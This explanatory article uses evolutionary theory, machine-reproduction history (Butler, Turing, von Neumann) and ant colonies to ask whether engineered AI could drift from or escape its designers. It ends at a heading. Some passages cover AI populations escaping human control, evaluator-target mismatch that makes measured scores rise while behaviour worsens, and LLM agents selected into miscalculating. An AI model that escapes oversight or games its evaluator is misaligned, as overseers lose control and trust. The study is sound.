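# Biological analogies for AI: evolution, swarms and whether engineered systems can evolve past their designers

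## How selection works on anything that is copied

Biological analogies for artificial intelligence compare machines and software with evolving populations, with insect colonies that coordinate without a leader, and sometimes with fictional species such as the Zerg, the swarming aliens of the video game *StarCraft*. The comparison with evolution goes back to 1863. It raises the question of whether something people built for a purpose can change, over many rounds of copying, until it no longer serves its builders. Answering that question takes some evolutionary theory, little of which depends on biology.

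### What "evolving past the designers" can mean

The phrase "evolve past their designers" can mean at least three different things. One is that a machine exceeds its designers in ability. A chess program that beats everyone who worked on it has done this without evolving, and it still does the job its programmers wanted.

A population of programs may also drift from its intended function. Over generations of copying it comes to do its job badly, or to do some other job, and spreads anyway. (This is drift in the everyday sense, not the random "genetic drift" of population genetics.)

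Finally, the designers may lose control over reproduction. Whoever decides which copies get made can, in principle, discard a variant that has drifted. Once copying continues without anyone making that decision, the population is feral, like the descendants of farm animals that breed on their own.

Any of these events can happen without the others. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin described tumours as natural selection among cells, in which the normal check on cell division fails and the fast-dividing cells crowd out their neighbours. A tumour no longer performs its function and has escaped control over its reproduction, but nobody would call it more capable than the tissue it grew from. So evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable is not by itself evidence that they are drifting or escaping.

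Much of the recent argument is about whether evolving AI could escape human control. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Their critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, disputes how near uncontrolled evolution of such systems is, but their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) notes that he agrees it would be a serious threat.

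### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Second, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

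The conditions in the list are not specific to genes, cells or organisms. Lewontin stressed that heredity here requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which could come from chromosomes, from other material in the cell or from culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster.

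His clearest non-living case came from test-tube work by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that replicates it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which replicated faster than the original. When the mixture contained an inhibitor of RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, an hour of unchecked copying would increase the ratio of mutants to originals about 42,000-fold. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every 1.0 minutes and the mutant had no advantage. Fitness, the expected number of copies a variant leaves relative to its rivals, therefore depends on the variant's surroundings. The inhibitor was a selection pressure, a feature of the surroundings that made one variant leave more copies than another.

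In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) refined the requirements for selection in ways that matter for software. Fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, average height rises, even if height makes no difference to reproduction afterwards. Heredity need not be exact. If the other conditions hold, parents and offspring need only resemble each other more than random members of different generations do. Variation need not be random either. Selection can act on changes that already tend to be useful, although it then explains less of the result. An engineer's deliberate edit to a program can therefore supply variation just as a copying error in RNA can.

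A modest difference in growth rate adds up quickly. For example, two variants, A and B, might each start with 100 copies. In every round, the number of A grows by 10% while the number of B stays the same.

| Round | Copies of A | Copies of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 259 | 100 | 72.2% |
| 25 | 1,083 | 100 | 91.6% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 100 | 99.2% |

In general, if A starts with share p and multiplies w times as fast as B, its share after t rounds is

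p·wᵗ / (p·wᵗ + 1 − p).

B never loses a copy in this example, but its share of the population falls sharply because A grows faster. A variant can therefore become a tiny share of a population without anyone deleting it.

The starting share matters less than one might expect. If A begins as one copy in a million, it needs about 145 rounds to reach half the population and another 50 to reach 99.2%. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a version of this for populations in a changing environment, where the delay grows with the logarithm of the favoured variant's initial rarity. If the starting share is zero, the delay is infinite, because selection only changes the proportions of what already exists. Something else, such as mutation, learning or an engineer, has to introduce any new behaviour.

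The factor 1.1 is an average, and a rare variant can die out by bad luck. If each copy leaves a random number of copies with mean 1.1 (the standard Poisson assumption), a lineage that starts from one copy goes extinct about 82 times in 100. The speed of reproduction also matters. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual of both types leaves two offspring, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. After ten days, a single A has become 1,024 and a single B only 32. Software can go through a copying cycle in seconds, so speed will often matter more for programs than for animals.

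### Traits that change although nobody selected them

So far each variant has had one property that mattered. Real organisms have many, and these do not vary independently. A trait can therefore change under selection because it is linked to another trait that affects reproduction. Biologists call this a correlated response, and breeders have long had to deal with it.

The standard formula is the geneticist Russell Lande's:

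Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the list of changes in the average of each trait over one generation. The list β contains the selection gradients. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* defines a trait's gradient as the change in fitness when that trait alone changes and the others stay constant. G is a square table of what parents can pass on. As *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* sets it out, the diagonal of G holds the additive genetic variance of each trait, roughly the part of the variation that makes offspring resemble their parents. The entries off the diagonal hold the covariances, which measure how far two traits travel together in inheritance. For two traits the formula becomes

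change in trait 1 = (variance of 1 × β₁) + (covariance × β₂)

change in trait 2 = (variance of 2 × β₂) + (covariance × β₁).

Suppose a shepherd lets smaller sheep leave more lambs and pays no attention to horns. Let body size and horn size each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8, and let selection be −0.5 on body size and 0 on horn size. Body size changes by 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.5. Horn size changes by 1 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The horns shrink almost as fast as the bodies, though small horns give no sheep any advantage. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of *Brassica rapa*, uses the term "direct response" for changes like the one in body size and "indirect response" for changes like the one in horn size.

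The effect can reverse the direction of change. Suppose the shepherd now also favours long horns, with a gradient of +0.3. The direct response adds 0.3 to horn size and the indirect response subtracts 0.4, so horns still shrink, by 0.1 per generation. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* gives this kind of linkage, often with unmeasured traits, as a reason why wild populations fail to evolve as predicted or evolve in the opposite direction. The equation relies on idealisations, including an infinite sexual population and traits that depend on very many genes of tiny effect.

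The properties of AI systems are also linked, though not by genes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of language-model agents, which are language models given instructions, tools and a task, in this case arithmetic. In one market, the agents paid for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced, but not for wrong answers. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Writing out intermediate steps uses tokens but helps a model calculate correctly, so selection for shorter text also lowered accuracy.

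Across all 1,751 agents in the study, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. This is close to the 0.8 in the sheep example, but it describes how the agents behaved, whereas G contains only what offspring inherit. No one has shown that Lande's equation predicts the size of such changes in software, but its qualitative warning still applies. A designer who selects on one measurable property also changes every property linked to it, so the system can drift from its intended function.

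### Natural selection, breeding and learning

In natural selection, some variants leave more copies than others without anyone choosing them, whereas in artificial selection, or breeding, a person decides which ones reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considers this distinction theoretically unimportant within biology. The arithmetic above supports him, because a factor of 1.1 gives the same shares whether a drought or a farmer causes it. Lande's equation is also the same in both cases. Even a breeder with full control over reproduction gets the unwanted −0.4, so a population can move away from its intended function while people still control which members reproduce.

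The division matters a great deal for control, though, because a breeder can notice the shrinking horns and change the rule. People disagree about whether today's AI development amounts to domestication, in which humans control reproduction and choose the traits. The boundary is also blurry. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the rules of their market, but no one read the prompts and picked winners. Similarly, a million customers can each choose a chatbot for their own reasons without any of them choosing how the population of chatbots changes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the contrast between breeder and ecosystem but object that regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

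Learning is a different process from both. It changes a single system during its existence, and it can work on a system that has no rivals or offspring. Most modern AI learns by gradient descent. Training begins with a model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are more or less random, and with a formula that measures the model's error on examples. A language model's error is large when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. An algorithm computes, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats the cycle many times. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w up to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves w to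 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, where the error is zero. Large models are trained the same way, but they have billions of parameters, and their error depends on those parameters in a far less regular way.

No part of that procedure requires a population. There is one set of parameters, and it changes in place. Some researchers would soften the contrast: *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation for a New Design Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that one can see training by gradient descent in very large networks as variation and selection among parts inside the network. Even on that view the variation is internal to one system, whereas evolution in the ordinary sense acts on variants of whole systems. (Comparisons between gradient descent and human evolution are a separate matter, with a literature of their own.)

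Lo and Zhao's model shows how selection and learning combine. After the environment changes, one lineage already behaves in the new best way, while the other keeps its old habit. The population's average distance from the best behaviour is therefore the old-habit lineage's share of the population multiplied by that lineage's own distance. If it makes up 60% of the population and its behaviour is off by 0.5, the average is off by 0.3. Selection reduces the lineage's share, and learning reduces its distance, provided that offspring inherit what their parents learned.

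Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Animals show little of it in their genes, but software allows it easily. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, gives Lamarckian inheritance as one reason to expect AI to evolve fast. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, a population with inherited learning closed 99% of its shortfall in growth in 223 generations when learning removed 1% of the remaining distance each generation, and in 22 generations when it removed 10%.

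Lo and Zhao also examine agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep whichever an evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes rather than the evaluator's ratings. This result depends on the model's built-in assumption that growth tracks the right behaviour. In Pilgrim's token market, by contrast, the variants that spread were the ones that miscalculated.

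### What could be the copied unit in AI

To apply this to AI, we have to specify what is being copied. There are several candidates, and they meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees.

A model's weights are the parameters set by training, and a computer can copy them without error. Copying alone therefore gives perfect heredity but no variation. Variation arises when someone fine-tunes a copy, which means training it further on new examples. A fine-tuned variant resembles its parent more than an unrelated model, which is all the heredity that Godfrey-Smith requires.

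*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disputes how much of this happens unaided. It argues that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic entities, they seldom produce offspring by combining parameters, and even a swarm of models converges if all of them minimise the same error on the same data. This is a good objection to treating training itself as Darwinian evolution. It is weaker when many people fine-tune the same model for different purposes, and it barely applies to units that are easy to rewrite.

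Prompts are the easiest of all to copy. Pilgrim's agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote a profitable survivor's prompt, and a new agent started work with the result. Only the prompt varied and passed from parent to offspring, so the population evolved while the model's weights stayed fixed.

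The code around a model can play the same role. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents rewrite their own code and test each new version. Later agents inherit the edits that help. These edits are purposeful, but that does not disqualify them by Godfrey-Smith's standard.

Firms are the least obvious candidate. Economists have long treated market competition as an evolutionary process, and Pilgrim and colleagues build on that tradition. A company that deploys AI has habits, such as which model it uses, what instructions it writes, and how much it tests before a release. Rivals imitate the habits that seem profitable. Imitation is a loose form of heredity and the generations are slow, but the three conditions can still hold.

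Selection on one unit can run against selection on another. Lewontin described a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies faster inside the cell than its normal counterpart, but a mould that carries only the abnormal kind dies. Both kinds persist because selection among particles favours the abnormal one while selection among moulds removes it. Selection on prompts and selection on firms could conflict in the same way. Wrong answers carry no penalty in Pilgrim's token market, but a real company whose arithmetic service was right one time in ten would presumably lose its customers, and its prompts would disappear with it. Customers take time to notice errors and firms take time to fail, however, and a population of prompts can turn over many times before then.

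## Machines that reproduce, from Butler to von Neumann (1863–1966)

In 1860, a year after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, his American colleague Asa Gray explained natural selection to magazine readers with a story about boats. Owners make small changes to their boats' rudders and rigs. If boats could breed, they would pass these changes on, people would keep the best sort for each use, and the older sorts would go extinct. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin quote the story in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines, as perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Gray called the process natural selection, but it is selective breeding, because people choose which boats to keep.

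Gray only wanted to explain animals. Three years later, Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, started the argument that machines themselves might evolve and that people should worry about it. He made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius.

### Butler's argument

Butler began with how quickly machines had changed, from the lever to the engines of a giant steamship, while animals and plants had barely changed. He thought machines developed through their usefulness to people, much as organisms develop through natural selection. He traced the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and wrote that if everyone took to watches, clocks would die out like the ancient reptiles. He also saw people giving machines more power to regulate themselves, while relying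 on them more each year and spending more of their lives tending them. He concluded that machines would eventually rule, and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans.

He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. The letter is inconsistent about reproduction. Butler first said that people would always handle it, then allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since nothing would please people more and machines already helped to make machines. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he argued that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves.

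It is hard to know how seriously to take this. In an 1865 letter, Butler gave a much friendlier picture, describing machines as extra limbs of the human body. But he kept returning to the idea. In his preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon*, he said that the 1863 letter was the first part of the novel to be written. In another preface, he denied that the chapters on machines were an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd.

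Those chapters (1872) present a treatise by a writer in an imaginary country. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of them, this writer fears how fast machines are turning into something else, though he fears no existing machine. He wants to destroy the more advanced ones while they are still harmless. He also notes that when one locomotive whistles and another gets out of the way, the warning passes through a driver's ears, and that a later machine may not need the driver.

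In the treatise, Butler also answers the objection that machines don't breed. According to Taylor and Dorin, he pointed out that clover needs bees to reproduce and that most ants leave reproduction to a few specialists. So machines can reproduce collectively, by making other machines, without any one machine copying itself. Most machines of his day were already made by other machines.

Most of this argument doesn't need natural selection. Human choice is enough to explain why machines improve. Dependence requires no selection at all, because people can forget how to do without useful machines, and each step towards that can be sensible. One step in *Erewhon* does need natural selection among people. Butler worried that if machines made the weak as capable as the strong, strength would stop affecting who survives, and the human body would degenerate.

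The transfer of power is the weak step in the argument. A town that depends on its water pump is in the power of whoever runs the pump, not of the pump itself. For machines to rule, they would have to behave in ways that promote their own spread at their users' expense. This could happen in two ways. People might keep choosing machines that appeal to them but harm them, which is roughly Butler's complaint in *Erewhon* that machines prey on a preference for material over spiritual interests. Or machines might reproduce without anyone choosing, and natural selection could then favour whatever spreads.

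Butler's final argument, that people who cannot give up machines must be their slaves, fails as stated, because people cannot give up farming either and are not slaves to wheat. But dependence does weaken people's control. A breeder controls a population by refusing to breed from some of its members, and refusing is harder when people depend on them.

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described natural selection among machines in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club. He imagined a machine full of wheels. When two wheels turned together, the machine linked them with a loose band, and each repetition tightened the band, so the machine learned associations. He then supposed that it could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation".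 This scenario meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and no person chooses which machines succeed. However, Marshall didn't explain how the machine would copy itself, and his paper remained unpublished until 1994.

### Turing's child machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing used evolution as a recipe for building an intelligent machine. Writing a program that imitates an adult mind seemed to him too hard. He proposed to write one that imitates a child's mind and then to educate it. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing matched the parts of this procedure to evolution:

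| Building a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the child machine | Mutations |
| Judgement of the experimenter | Natural selection |

The last row again describes breeding, and Turing expected the process to be faster than evolution because a person was in charge. An intelligent experimenter can judge whether a change helps without waiting to see what survives. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a fix. For example, if one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty, replacing parts at random without keeping track takes 1,000 attempts on average to hit the right one, compared with one attempt after a correct diagnosis.

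Turing still saw a use for chance. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). One can count upwards from 51 or guess at random. Guessing may repeat a failure, but it requires no record of past attempts and avoids the risk of having to search a long stretch without solutions first. He thought guessing was better for learning, because many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher. Evolution has to work this way, since nothing records which genetic combinations have already been tried.

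Turing distinguished educating a child machine from searching for a good one, which is the distinction between learning and selection. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. This limits the advantage he claimed for the experimenter, because tracing a weakness to its cause requires some understanding of the machine. Without that understanding, the experimenter can only judge behaviour and try another change.

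### How a machine can build a copy of itself

Turing's experimenter does all the building. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early computers, asked whether a machine could build another machine like itself. He outlined an answer in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. An automaton here is any machine that follows definite rules. He gave more detail in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited, together with an unfinished manuscript of 1952–53, as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

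Organisms reproduce, and over evolutionary time some of their descendants have become far more elaborate. Yet there is a natural argument that self-reproduction is impossible. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another must contain a full plan of it, plus the equipment to carry out the plan. So it seems that the maker must always be more complicated than the product, and that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last.

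To settle the matter, von Neumann imagined a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts floating in it. The parts come in only a dozen or so kinds, including girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut, and elements that handle signals. The choice of parts matters because the problem would disappear if a part could already reproduce, and would become one of chemistry if the parts were single atoms.

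His automaton has three components and a description.

- The constructor, A, can build any machine out of the floating parts if someone supplies a description of it. The description is a chain of girders on which a side piece stands for 1 and a gap for 0. A uses up the chain as it builds.
- The copier, B, duplicates any such chain. It does not interpret the chain, much as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without cooking anything.
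- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.

None of the three can reproduce alone, but together they can if the chain attached to them describes A + B + C. The cycle runs as follows.

| Step | Machines | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| B turns the description into three | 1 | 3 |
| A builds A + B + C and uses up one description | 2 | 2 |
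| C leaves one description with each machine | 2 | 2 |

Von Neumann's own version made two copies of the description at the second step. As Burks noted, this leaves the offspring with a description and the parent without one, so the parent cannot reproduce again. Making three copies allows both the parent and the offspring to reproduce.

Von Neumann argued that the procedure is not circular, even though A + B + C has to exist before anyone can describe it and the description has to exist before the machine can copy itself. One can design A, B and C to work on any description, then write the description of this particular machine and attach it without changing the design.

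A must read the description as instructions, and B must copy it without interpreting it. If the description served only as instructions, it would have to include a description of itself for the offspring to receive one, and that second description would need a third, without end. Von Neumann expressed this difficulty in terms of size. In the version he worked out later, machines are patterns on a grid of square cells, and a description lists the state of every cell, with punctuation in between. A machine that fills a rectangle of n cells then needs a description at least 2n + 12 cells long. For a 100-by-100 square, that is 20,012 cells, which will not fit into the 10,000 it describes. The copier, B, removes the problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length.

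Von Neumann had the machine work from a description of itself instead of copying its body directly. His main reason was that a copier has to probe each part to identify it, and probing a working machine may set off reactions that change it, whereas a description stays the same while the copier examines it.

### Inherited changes and the threshold of complexity

Von Neumann didn't want to count every kind of self-copying as reproduction, because growing crystals copy themselves too. He suggested that real self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations, which his automaton has. Its description can include any extra device, F, that plays no part in reproduction, so that the machine builds A + B + C + F. If a random change to the description affects only F, the machine can still reproduce and pass the change on.

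A change to the working parts of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. If the change is to F itself, the offspring still gets a normal F, because A builds from the description, which hasn't changed. But if the change is to the passage of the description that covers F, the offspring gets a modified device, F′. It also gets B's copy of the altered description, so its own offspring will have F′ too. A change to the passage on A, B or C is also passed to the offspring, but generally leaves it sterile. Most random mutations are therefore fatal to the lineage, and a few are harmless and heritable.

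In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell. He added that the comparison is limited, because a gene probably gives cues to an existing body and does not specify the whole organism.

Von Neumann's larger question was whether an automaton can make something more complicated than itself. By "complication" he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, though he admitted that he had no proper definition or measure. He proposed that machines below a certain size can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make equals or superiors, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts but said he had no good estimate.

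The construction refutes the claim that a maker must always be more complicated than its product. When A + B + C is given a description that includes F, it builds a machine with more parts than its own. But the gain is limited, because von Neumann considered a description to be as complicated as the thing described, and in this case someone had to write the description. For complication to grow without a designer, random changes would have to lengthen or rearrange the description into something that works better. The construction allows this but doesn't determine how often it would happen.

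Von Neumann listed five questions about automata. He promised affirmative answers to those about construction and self-reproduction but was more cautious about the fifth, whether automata can evolve from simpler to more complicated types and from less to more efficient ones. Answering it would first require a definition of "efficient." Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, give him more credit, saying he showed how heritable mutations could produce ever more complex machines. That seems right if "could" means only that this is logically possible.

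Selection might even work against the designer here. Suppose that F is the useful device for which somebody built the machine, that it takes up a tenth of the description, and that the time needed to reproduce is proportional to the description's length. A mutant that loses F completes ten generations while the original completes nine. If each machine makes one copy per generation, equal starting numbers become a ratio of two to one in that time, and about a thousand to one after ninety generations of the original. The population gets better at copying and stops doing its job. (This calculation is not von Neumann's, but self-copying programs have since put its logic to the test.)

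Von Neumann also left out much that a physical machine would need. His automaton has no energy source and cannot repair itself, and its parts are supplied ready-made. He told his audience that taking the parts for granted had thrown out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. The grid version needs about 200,000 cells for one machine and its description, far more than the computers of his time could handle. The first implementation, a simplified one, appeared only in 1995. Software avoids some of these obstacles, because a stored program is already a passive description that a computer can both copy and execute. Current disputes about AI systems that copy themselves are therefore not about whether self-copying is logically possible.

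Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher who joined von Neumann's group at Princeton as a visitor in 1953, tested what reproduction and mutation achieve in practice. He skipped the problem of construction and started with numbers that copied themselves along a strip of squares. Under his first rules, which he had worked through by hand on graph paper, a 3 placed a copy of itself three squares away on one side, and a −3 placed a copy of itself three squares away on the other. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The population adapted to its surroundings and then stabilized. Barricelli complained that the numbers would never become anything more than numbers, however many mutations occurred.

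Barricelli made more progress when he changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. On the Princeton computer, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, exchanged material and repaired damage. Parasites also appeared. After making successful groups compete with each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. In 1960 he had groups fight for space by playing a simple board game, with part of each group's sequence of numbers serving as its strategy. According to Taylor and Dorin, play improved in several runs but not consistently, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that stopped its host from improving.

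## Ant colonies and the algorithms modelled on them (1959–2010s)

An ant colony has nothing like the controller that started the other parts of von Neumann's automaton in the right order. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and no worker knows what the whole colony needs, yet colonies build nests, collect food and move to new nests. Computer scientists turned some of the ants' methods into algorithms in the early 1990s, and people now use ant colonies as a model for groups of AI agents. How far the model applies to these groups depends on how colonies coordinate and why their members cooperate.

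### Coordination without a leader

*A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two accounts of insect societies that biologists long held. Some treated the colony as a whole with its own laws. Others, such as the French biologist Étienne Rabaud, held that each insect works as if it were alone. Neither account could explain why the insects' separate work fits together.

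In 1959, the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé explained how termites coordinate their building, after watching them rebuild their nests. According to *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999), the termites begin by dropping pellets of earth at random. Where enough pellets land close together, the heap stimulates passing termites to add more, and it grows into a pillar or an arch. Grassé called this stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment instead of orders or direct messages.

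The solitary wasp *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first, because a round hole normally starts the sequence. A wasp that works this way doesn't need to remember what it has done. In a social species, any worker can therefore take over from any other, because the half-built structure triggers the next step.

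Many ants use stigmergy to find food. As they walk between the nest and a food source, they deposit pheromone, a chemical other ants can smell, and ants tend to follow the path where the smell is strongest.

Harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest forage without such trails. Wind and floods scatter the seeds they eat, so finding one seed doesn't guarantee that there are others nearby. *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions* describes how a forager travels up to 20 metres from the nest, searches alone and returns as soon as it has a seed. The colony has to regulate how many foragers it sends out, because they lose water in the heat but the colony gets its water from the seeds they bring back.

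The biologist Deborah Gordon, who has studied these ants for decades, explains their solution in *The Collective Wisdom of Ants* (Scientific American, 2016). A forager waits in the nest until it has met enough foragers coming back with food. When seeds are plentiful, searches are short and foragers return more often, so more ants go out. For example, if 100 ants are outside and an average trip takes 20 minutes, five return every minute. If seeds become scarce and trips take 40 minutes, only 2.5 return every minute, and departures slow down without any ant having to estimate how much food there is.

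Ants recognise each other's tasks by smell when their antennae touch. Gordon and her colleague Michael Greene coated small glass beads with odours extracted from ants that did particular jobs and put the beads into nests. They could change a colony's behaviour by changing how often ants met the beads. So the ants respond to the rate of contact with an odour, and nothing else about a returning forager seems necessary. (This is not stigmergy, since the ants meet directly and leave no trace.)

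Foragers stop leaving the nest when none return. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* gives an example in which no forager returns for 20 minutes, perhaps because a predator is outside, and departures stop. By contrast, turtle ants in the Mexican tropical forest keep circulating along their trails unless something stops them, such as contact with ants of another species. Gordon relates the difference to the resources a colony uses when its ants go out, which are high in a desert and low in a humid forest, where competitors may take any food source that a colony abandons.

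### The double-bridge experiments

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues tested how pheromone trails produce a collective choice. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches of equal length, so neither branch was a better choice. At first the ants used both about equally. Then, by chance, slightly more ants took one branch. The extra pheromone they left attracted still more ants, until nearly the whole colony used that branch. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle note in *Ant Colony Optimization* (2006) that over repeated trials the colony settled on each branch about half the time.

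In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss and colleagues (1989) made one branch longer than the other. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, report that the colony settled on the short branch in most of 14 trials where the long branch was twice its length.

This can happen without any ant comparing the branches. Suppose crossing the short branch takes one minute and crossing the long one takes two. Ants that take the short branch both ways return after two minutes, and those that take the long one both ways return after four. The short branch therefore has more pheromone when the first ants return, and the next ants to leave the nest are more likely to take it.

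Dorigo and colleagues considered pheromone evaporation negligible because a trial lasts only about an hour. Other species may find short paths in other ways. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that in the garden ant *Lasius niger*, U-turns on a branch contributed much more to the choice of path than trail laying in both directions.

The researchers described the ants' choices with a formula. If A ants have already used one branch and B ants the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

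P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ].

The number k sets how much traffic a branch needs before it has much influence, and n sets how strongly ants favour the busier branch. Simulations matched the experiments when k was about 20 and n about 2. With those values, if 30 ants have used branch A and 10 have used branch B, the next ant takes A with probability 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400, or 73.5%.

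That is slightly less than the 75% of ants that have used A so far, so A's lead isn't yet self-reinforcing. The same three-to-one lead has a different effect when more or fewer ants have passed.

| Ants on A | Ants on B | A's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 54.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 73.5% |
| 300 | 100 | 75% | 87.7% |

The ants mostly ignore a small early lead. Once traffic is heavy, the probability that the next ant takes A is higher than A's share of past traffic, so the lead grows until almost every ant uses A. This requires n to be greater than 1. With n = 1, the chance in the last row would be 72.7%, below A's existing share, and the colony would keep using both branches.

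The researchers fitted the formula to the behaviour of whole colonies, not single ants. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, tracked single ants in an open arena and estimated the pheromone at each spot from earlier traffic. The ants turned towards the stronger side by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their sum. This is a proportional response, like n = 1 in the formula, but Perna and colleagues showed that the colony can still reach a consensus. If ants respond proportionally but also veer off at random, their choices at a fork follow a steeper curve much like the one in the formula, so a colony can react more sharply to a difference in pheromone than its members do.

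### When ants follow a bad trail

The same feedback can keep a colony on a longer path. In 18 further trials that Bonabeau and colleagues report, the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colonies kept using the long branch. According to the formula, if 500 ants have taken the long branch and none the short one, the next ant has a 0.15% chance of taking the short branch (20² / (20² + 520²)). An occasional ant will still take it, but the pheromone it leaves there hardly changes the odds for the next one. Argentine ants' trail pheromone also lasts too long for the old trail to fade in time.

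Army ants can fail in a worse way. They are nearly blind and rely heavily on the trail of the ants ahead. If part of a column loses contact with the rest and its front runners meet their own trail, the group walks in a circle, and every lap strengthens the trail. The naturalist William Beebe described a circle in British Guiana that was about 370 metres round and lasted two days. Each ant took about two and a half hours to walk a lap. Many died of exhaustion before a few stragglers broke away and the others followed them. In a smaller circle that the psychologist T. C. Schneirla reported in 1944, most of the ants died.

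Every ant in the circle is doing what normally leads it to food or back to its nestmates. A fresh trail is usually good evidence that other ants are heading somewhere useful, but the ants in the circle are following a trail they laid themselves. Harvester ants are less at risk of this because a forager that receives no signal stays in the nest.

### From trails to an algorithm

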